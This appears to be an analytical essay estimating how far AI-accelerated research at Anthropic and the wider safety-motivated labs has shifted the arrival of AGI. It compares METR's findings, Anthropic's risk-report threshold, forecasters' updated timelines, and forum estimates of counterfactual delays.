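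Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold from using internal models, which fits Cotra's guess well. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and other estimates are lower. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

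*My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that research engineers at both OpenAI and Anthropic work about 1.6 times as fast because of AI, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. If these figures are about right, AI can't have caused much of the acceleration in the first few months of the speedup. This agrees with METR's view that other factors were important at first.

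### Anthropic's threshold and the new forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automated research also has to be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

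In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

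Anthropic then told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It has not endorsed METR's guess that AI already causes most of the speed-up.

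The AI Futures Project accepted METR's figures as stated and shortened its forecasts the same day. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. (If AI accounts for 80 per cent of an extra 0.9, the factor is 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7.) In August, three of the same forecasters had shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. For the new forecasts, the project used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

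| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the growth in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
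| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and two may rely on employees' own reports. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised, as he thought the labs had been saying much the same thing for some time. He pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and contrasted this with Greenblatt's forecast of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

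Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher sooner than his co-authors did, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. He now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, so his median moved at least a year earlier in three months. This change in his forecast doesn't mean that Anthropic brought AGI a year closer in that time.

### Why a lab's speed-up is not a timeline shift

Suppose one lab will reach AGI at time T₁ and the next lab at T₂. If the first lab disappears and every other lab carries on exactly as before, AGI arrives at T₂. The leader's direct effect on the date is therefore

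direct timeline shift ≤ T₂ − T₁.

The shift may be smaller than this because the remaining labs could hire the leader's researchers and buy the chips it would have used. Removing a lab that is not in the lead has no direct effect, however fast it is improving.

T₂ − T₁ is the lead when AGI arrives, which may be very different from the lead today. It also depends on how fast the second lab is moving by then. A lab that works at double speed for six months makes twelve months of its usual progress, so it gains six months on its old trend. The table assumes that the front-runner reaches AGI at the end of those six months and has only one serious rival.

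| Lab's position at the start | Rival's speed | Lab's lead at the end, in old-speed progress | Direct timeline shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | Unchanged | 6 months | Up to 6 months |
| Level with its rival | Doubles two months later | 2 months | Up to 1 month |
| Level with its rival | Doubles at the same time | None | None |
| Three months behind | Unchanged | 3 months | Up to 3 months |
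| Seven months behind | Unchanged | None | None |

In the second row, the rival makes ten months' worth of progress in the six months. It then needs only one month to make the remaining two months' worth, because it is also working at double speed.

METR estimates that Anthropic gained nearly eleven months on its old trend during the year to October 2026. Treating that gain as its current lead over its rivals would assume that it started level with them and that they kept to the old speed, and neither assumption looks right.

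### How far ahead Anthropic is

After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared the companies in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The industry's best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which overtook the others. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they also began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before the two accelerations, and it is now doing so again and has taken the lead.

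On this account, Anthropic used much of its extra progress to catch up, which did not by itself bring AGI any closer. Its lead would grow slowly. If Anthropic now moves 10 per cent faster than OpenAI, it will be about five weeks ahead a year after drawing level, measured by how long OpenAI would take to reach the same point. If it moves 20 per cent faster, the lead will be about ten weeks. The blogger gave neither the exact difference in speed nor the date when the two companies drew level, and described the data as sparse and noisy.

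nostalgebraist also doubted that AI assistance explains Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI accelerated similarly before coding agents were very useful, so Anthropic may simply have been late to benefit from large-scale training of models to reason. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause. METR saw a great deal of evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and its 80 per cent figure applies to the current acceleration, not to its start. But the estimate of Anthropic's lead doesn't depend on the cause, because a company that catches up with another has only drawn level, whether it did so by using AI agents or by adopting a training method late.

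Public comparisons also miss the companies' unreleased models. dprkay estimated from METR's graph that two of Anthropic's unreleased models were only about three weeks of progress ahead of related public ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calculated a lead of about a month for an unreleased model in the company's August report. However, that model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thought the general index probably understated the model's lead. If so, Anthropic could be further ahead in automating research than its benchmark scores suggest, though OpenAI and Google may well be holding back strong models too.

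OpenAI and Google both have models close to Anthropic's best, and the best openly available models, which are mostly Chinese, are some months behind. If OpenAI is second, Anthropic's lead is probably weeks or a few months, and its direct effect on the date of AGI can't be much larger unless the lead grows. This estimate excludes Anthropic's past influence on its rivals, including its part in the timing of ChatGPT.

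Anthropic's lead might grow quickly if AI keeps accelerating AI research, but the delay would grow only if OpenAI could not match that acceleration, for example because Anthropic kept a much better research model to itself. Cotra warned that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If OpenAI went through the same acceleration three months later, it would reach AGI only three months later.

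### Indirect effects and the removal of all three labs

Holding the other labs fixed simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic, because labs copy and compete with one another. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft would shrink the leader's advantage over Chinese developers. But without the leader, those developers would have nothing to steal from it and might need many more months, so a company with a small lead can still have a large effect on their progress.

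The redactions in METR's report were meant to prevent effects of this kind. They may have kept the details from rivals, but rivals still learned that AI seems to have roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, which may be reason enough for them to put more money into automating research.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core plan, as presented to investors, is to "close the loop", so that AI improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This suggests that the rivals would pursue the same goal with little encouragement. If they are likely to succeed without Anthropic, its absence would delay AGI only a little. The threat of losing to them also pushes Anthropic to hurry, and Mowshowitz notes that it will not slow down alone.

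Some of Anthropic's indirect effects could delay AGI. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and the company let METR collect evidence that Lifland and colleagues then used to argue for a pause. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor how much of the research AI does. Nobody has agreed to a pause so far, but if such evidence helped bring about a year-long pause across the industry, the delay could easily outweigh a lead of a few months over OpenAI.

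An estimate of weeks or a few months also understates the combined effect of all three safety-motivated labs, because Anthropic's closest competitors are the other two, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, three months ahead of Google DeepMind and eight months ahead of the best developer anywhere else, removing Anthropic would delay AGI by at most two months. Removing only OpenAI or only Google DeepMind would have no direct effect. Removing both Anthropic and OpenAI could delay AGI by up to three months, and removing all three could delay it by up to eight.

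Even eight months could be too low, because the developer left in the lead would have learned a great deal from the other three labs, which it could not have done if they had never existed. It could also be too high, because many of the three labs' researchers would have worked elsewhere, perhaps at Google. The answer depends more on whether Google would have tried to build AGI by now without DeepMind than on Anthropic's lead in 2026.

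## Why the estimates differ

Someone who thinks Google would have tried to build AGI by now without DeepMind will estimate a much smaller combined effect for the labs than someone who doubts it. Such assumptions explain some of the disagreement, but most of the writers were estimating different things. The table lists their estimates, roughly in order of how much of what actually happened each writer imagines removing.

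| Estimate by | Removed from history | Starting when | Timeline shift | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, January 2023 | His own work at OpenAI | 2017 | A few days | It added a few tenths of a per cent to progress |
| Christiano, January 2023 | ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | 1–4 weeks | 2–5% more investment, and more people |
| Habryka, January 2023 | ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | 8–16 weeks | The money aims at AGI; small chance of a transformed race |
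| Karnofsky's critic, 2023 | Anthropic | The previous nine months | 3–5 months | OpenAI released products earlier |
| Greenblatt, July 2023 | Safety-motivated staff at OpenAI | Not stated | 6 months–3 years | None |
| Karnofsky, July 2025 | Everyone who shares his fears | 2025 | "Slight" | Others would take their place |
| Karnofsky, July 2025 | Everyone who shares his fears | 10–20 years earlier | Much bigger, but moderate | Others were not far behind |
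| Forum commenter, about the end of 2023 | The three labs | End of 2023 | Perhaps a few decades | Nobody else was really aiming at AGI |
| Manheim, October 2025 | The labs and the worry about AGI | Before 2010 | Little or none | A late start on better chips |
| A reader of Manheim's essay | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | Not stated | 6–12 months behind by 2025 | Many people were interested in AI anyway |
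| LessWrong commenter, 2023 | The movement | Its beginnings | Under 4 years | A late start on better chips |
| LessWrong commenter, 2023 | The movement | Its beginnings | About 5 years on average | None |
| LessWrong commenter, 2023 | The movement | Its beginnings | 3% chance of over 10 years | The date depends on details, but not that much |
| LessWrong commenter, 2023 | The movement | Its beginnings | 10–40 years, as a supposed common view | None |

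### Comparing like with like

The estimates range from one week to forty years, a factor of about two thousand, but they differ far less on any single question. The two estimates for ChatGPT's release differ by a factor of sixteen at their extremes and about five at their middle values. Estimates for the whole movement range from six months to forty years, but the person who mentioned ten to forty years was describing what other people seemed to think. Without that figure, the upper end is about five years. Typical estimates are weeks for one release, months for one company's recent activity, and years for a movement, which is roughly the pattern we would see if everybody broadly agreed.

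People can argue for some time before noticing that they are imagining different changes to history. In one forum discussion, a participant suggested that the AI companies xAI and Inflection started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Another participant thought ChatGPT would have prompted them anyway, but had been imagining that Anthropic turned down Amazon's investment, not that Anthropic never existed. Amazon invested in September 2023, when both companies were already running, so a refusal could not have prevented either from starting.

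Some estimates still conflict after this sorting. The reader of Manheim's essay guessed that AI in 2025 would be only six months to a year behind without Yudkowsky or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, another early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI. Greenblatt's range for the effect of staff at OpenAI alone goes up to three years. Both could be right if the two writers' influence elsewhere slowed AI down, but a simpler explanation is that the estimates remove different people. Greenblatt imagined OpenAI without those staff, whereas the reader removed only the two writers and left the people they had influenced, many of whom might have built language models anyway out of curiosity. The reader was also estimating the lag in 2025, which could grow or shrink before AGI arrives.

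The estimate of a few decades is harder to explain, because its author imagined the three labs disappearing only at the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The author thought AGI was more like the Manhattan Project than the light bulb, because it takes talent, money and leaders who believe in the goal, all in one place. In the author's view, nobody outside the three labs seemed to have that combination. Others in the discussion pointed to Meta and Inflection, and expected the labs' former staff to found new companies. The author replied that many of those staff could do research but not run a company or raise billions.

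Three years later, the best Chinese models are only months behind those of the three labs. Chinese developers also learned from what the labs did after 2023, so a shutdown then might have delayed them by years, but a delay of decades seems far too long.

### One push or a faster pace

Christiano and Habryka agreed on how much money ChatGPT attracted but still disagreed about its effect on timelines, so they differ on what the money did. About half of Habryka's estimate seems to come from a small chance of a very large effect. Some of the rest may depend on whether ChatGPT gave the field a one-time boost or permanently increased its rate of progress.

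An estimate can depend heavily on whether a lab raised AI's abilities once or raised their rate of improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tracks AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes people. It extrapolates the trend to the date when AI can do tasks that take people a month. That date would be 0.6 years later if horizons were half as long as measured, and 4.8 years later if they took twice as long to double. A lab that doubled time horizons once would therefore bring the date forward by about seven months, while one that doubled their rate of growth would bring it forward by nearly five years.

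The same distinction roughly reproduces both estimates for ChatGPT. Suppose the release gave the field a one-time 5 per cent increase in computing power, and growth then continued as before. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so it takes eleven days to grow by 5 per cent. AGI would come eleven days early, within the one to two weeks that Christiano attributed to the extra investment. But if ChatGPT made all progress 5 per cent faster until AGI arrived, five years of work would take about four years and nine months. AGI would come twelve weeks early, in the middle of Habryka's range.

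Neither of them put it this way. A permanent increase of 5 per cent is a lot to expect from one product. The race between Google and Microsoft would have to stay fiercer for years than if GPT-4 had started it. That is unlikely if investment follows capability rather than hype, because investment would have caught up when GPT-4 came out.

Christiano and Habryka also started from different general expectations. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that safety researchers should usually account for a small part of progress in capabilities, since they are few, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding people to the field brings diminishing returns. A critic objected that capabilities are far easier to advance than alignment. Christiano replied that this makes everyone else in the field more productive too, so it doesn't change the safety researchers' share. Habryka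 started from the impression that people worried about AGI had already produced a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it.

Both can be right about different people. Christiano's argument applies well to somebody studying human feedback on a safety team, but hardly to Altman, who was trying to build AGI and could raise the money for it, or to Amodei when he was arguing for ten thousand chips.

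### Would anyone else have bothered?

The main disagreement about the movement as a whole is whether other people would have done similar work without it. Manheim's reader thought AI was already in the "groundwater". Philosophy students discussed thinking machines in introductory classes, Deep Blue's chess victory was a major cultural event, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would match people. On this view, somebody would have tried to make a much better chatbot as neural networks improved, and Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors sped things up slightly because many other people were looking for similar opportunities.

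Someone defending Manheim's story objected that this treats technology as predetermined. They said solar and nuclear power both languished for a couple of decades after people lost excitement about them. They also questioned whether Microsoft and Facebook, with their aims at the time, would have concentrated on language models if they had led AI development. Another forum participant gave an example of how slow a company can be to see an opportunity. In 2009, Nvidia refused to give Geoffrey Hinton a single graphics chip when he asked for one after publishing a major paper.

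These examples show that a feasible technology can go undeveloped for a long time because nobody funds it. But solar power was neglected partly because it was expensive compared with coal and gas. Language models were useful for translation and search while they were still small, so companies had commercial reasons to improve them even if they didn't believe in AGI. A delay of several decades is therefore unlikely, but one of several years is still possible, because a company that uses a small model for translation might not spend $100 million on a large one.

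The estimates also depend on how a delay in language models would affect the arrival of AGI. One commenter considered three possibilities when assessing OpenAI's effect. AGI might not need language models at all. Language models might always come a fairly fixed number of years before AGI. Or AGI might need them, but they could arrive at almost any time beforehand, with the gap set by something else, such as chips. The commenter thought a fixed gap was closest to the truth, because language models are impressive and practical enough to drive the development of AGI.

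If the time between language models and AGI is fixed, a lab that brought language models forward by three years also brought AGI forward by three years. If chips determine when AGI arrives, the main effect of the lab's work was that people got chatbots three years earlier. The commenter who estimated that the movement shortened the time to AGI by less than four years was close to the second view. A much higher estimate would be right only if progress had depended on a long series of ideas, and nobody who gave such an estimate argued that it had.

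Some of the remaining difference may be only apparent, because "in expectation" refers to an average and "leading guess" does not. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the movement brought AGI one year closer and a 20 per cent chance that it brought AGI twenty years closer. The average is 4.8 years, so someone with these beliefs could report either "about five years in expectation" or "my best guess is one year". Even if both used the same measure, this person would still disagree with the commenter who gave only a 3 per cent chance to a shift of more than ten years, because they differ on how often a few people change the course of history.

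### Whether small effects add up to large ones

If each event as important as ChatGPT's release shortened the time to AGI by one to four weeks, as Christiano estimated, a five-year shift (about 260 weeks) would take 65 to 260 such events. At Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks, it would take 16 to 33. Habryka thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total investment more than ChatGPT did, but it is hard to think of a dozen other events that important. If the labs contributed only a few products and discoveries, Christiano's figures would fit a total shift of months much better than one of years.

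The movement also supported the labs in many smaller ways. Remmelt listed career advice that recommended jobs at the labs, training programmes for researchers, a 2015 conference that Musk attended before co-founding OpenAI, and well-known academics who took positions at DeepMind. Remmelt proposed starting with verified grants because people easily become vague and speculative about indirect support. That is sensible for an inquiry into grants, but it leaves out the ways the movement probably had most of its effect.

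Even with a complete list, adding the separate shifts would give the wrong total. Let S(A) be the shift from removing A alone, and S(A, B) the shift from removing both A and B. The error from simple addition is

interaction = S(A, B) − S(A) − S(B).

Adding the separate effects of A and B underestimates their combined effect if they can replace each other (a positive interaction) and overestimates it if each is useless without the other (a negative interaction). The table gives a simplified example of each. The first assumes that either ChatGPT or GPT-4 could have started the boom, and that if neither had been released, another company would have started it a year after ChatGPT did. The second assumes that a company needs both its founder and its first investor, and that replacing either or both takes a year.

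| A and B | What is delayed | Without A | Without B | Without both | Sum of separate delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The AI boom | 15 weeks | 0 weeks | 52 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Founder and investor | The company | 52 weeks | 52 weeks | 52 weeks | 104 weeks |

Adding separate estimates for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can overstate or understate their combined effect. DeepMind helped to prompt the founding of OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff founded Anthropic, so adding estimates for the three foundings would count much of the later labs' work more than once. By 2026 the labs were close rivals that could largely replace one another, so adding the effects of removing each lab alone would greatly understate the effect of removing all three now.

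One way to divide a joint effect is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of removal. Removing ChatGPT delays the boom by 15 weeks if GPT-4 is still there and by 52 weeks if GPT-4 has already been removed, so ChatGPT's share is 33.5 weeks. Removing GPT-4 adds no delay if ChatGPT is still there and 37 weeks if ChatGPT has already been removed, so GPT-4's share is 18.5 weeks. The shares add up to the full 52 weeks, and this may be a fair way to distribute blame. But no combination of removals delays the boom by 33.5 weeks, so a Shapley value can't be used as an estimate of what would have happened.

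### How far to trust the figures

About a dozen people produced all of these estimates, mostly on two forums with many of the same readers, and they had often heard one another's views. The commenter who argued for less than four years had heard part of a conversation in which Habryka seemed to suspect more than ten, and Greenblatt compared his range with what other people had told him. Agreement between two of these estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

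The social setting may have distorted what people were willing to believe or write. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka reported that many people working on alignment had found it hard to think clearly in their social environment. Many thought their ideas had improved after they left Berkeley or distanced themselves from the community, though he didn't know whether the evidence supported this. Influential people had also asked him to delete or moderate posts and comments on subjects that included OpenAI's apparent lack of seriousness about alignment. Such pressure would tend to hide high estimates of the harm. But Habryka also suspected that some of his own gloom came from feeling alienated as the community became more professional, which could have raised his estimates.

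No expert survey or formal model seems to have estimated how much the safety-motivated labs shortened the time to AGI. The nearest thing to a survey is *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, a LessWrong poll in which readers could agree or disagree that Anthropic had brought AGI closer on balance. The poll covered only the direction of the effect, so a reader who thought Anthropic had brought AGI one day closer would vote the same way as one who thought it was ten years. Another forum poll included a size, but it was about whether progress in AI governance would delay dangerous AI by more than two years. A prediction market would not help much, because it needs an observable result to pay out on, and nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without the labs.

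The nearest formal model is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which estimates how much AI progress would be delayed if computing power grew more slowly. It assumes that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

If compute grows 20 per cent more slowly, time horizons do too, and progress that would have taken ten years takes twelve and a half. The same formula could estimate how much OpenAI shifted the timeline, but it would need the rate at which compute would have grown without the company, and the forum commenters disagree about that rate. The paper also takes its past growth rates from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has the most data on both compute and time horizons, so the relationship might not hold in a world without OpenAI.

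The paper's model uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The resulting delay is longer for tasks that AI must complete 80 per cent of the time than for tasks it must complete only half the time, because AI reaches the easier standard sooner, while compute is still growing fast. A stricter definition of AGI could similarly give a larger timeline shift for the same company. The informal estimates ignore this effect, and hardly anyone who offered a figure specified a definition.

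Even careful surveys of when AGI will arrive have produced unstable estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. In the later survey, the median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the technology, was 2116, down from 2164. The 69-year gap between these closely related milestones suggests that the wording of a question can affect an estimate more than any effect attributed to the labs.

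An estimate of a few months can still be useful when forecasts of AGI are off by years, because some errors cancel when the date with the labs is subtracted from the date without them. If DeepMind brought AGI forward by exactly two years, a forecaster who puts both dates a decade too late will still get the difference right. The errors do not cancel if the labs change the pace of research. Suppose AGI would take 10 per cent longer without them. The labs then bring it forward by two years if it is twenty years away with them, but by only about ten weeks if it is two years away.
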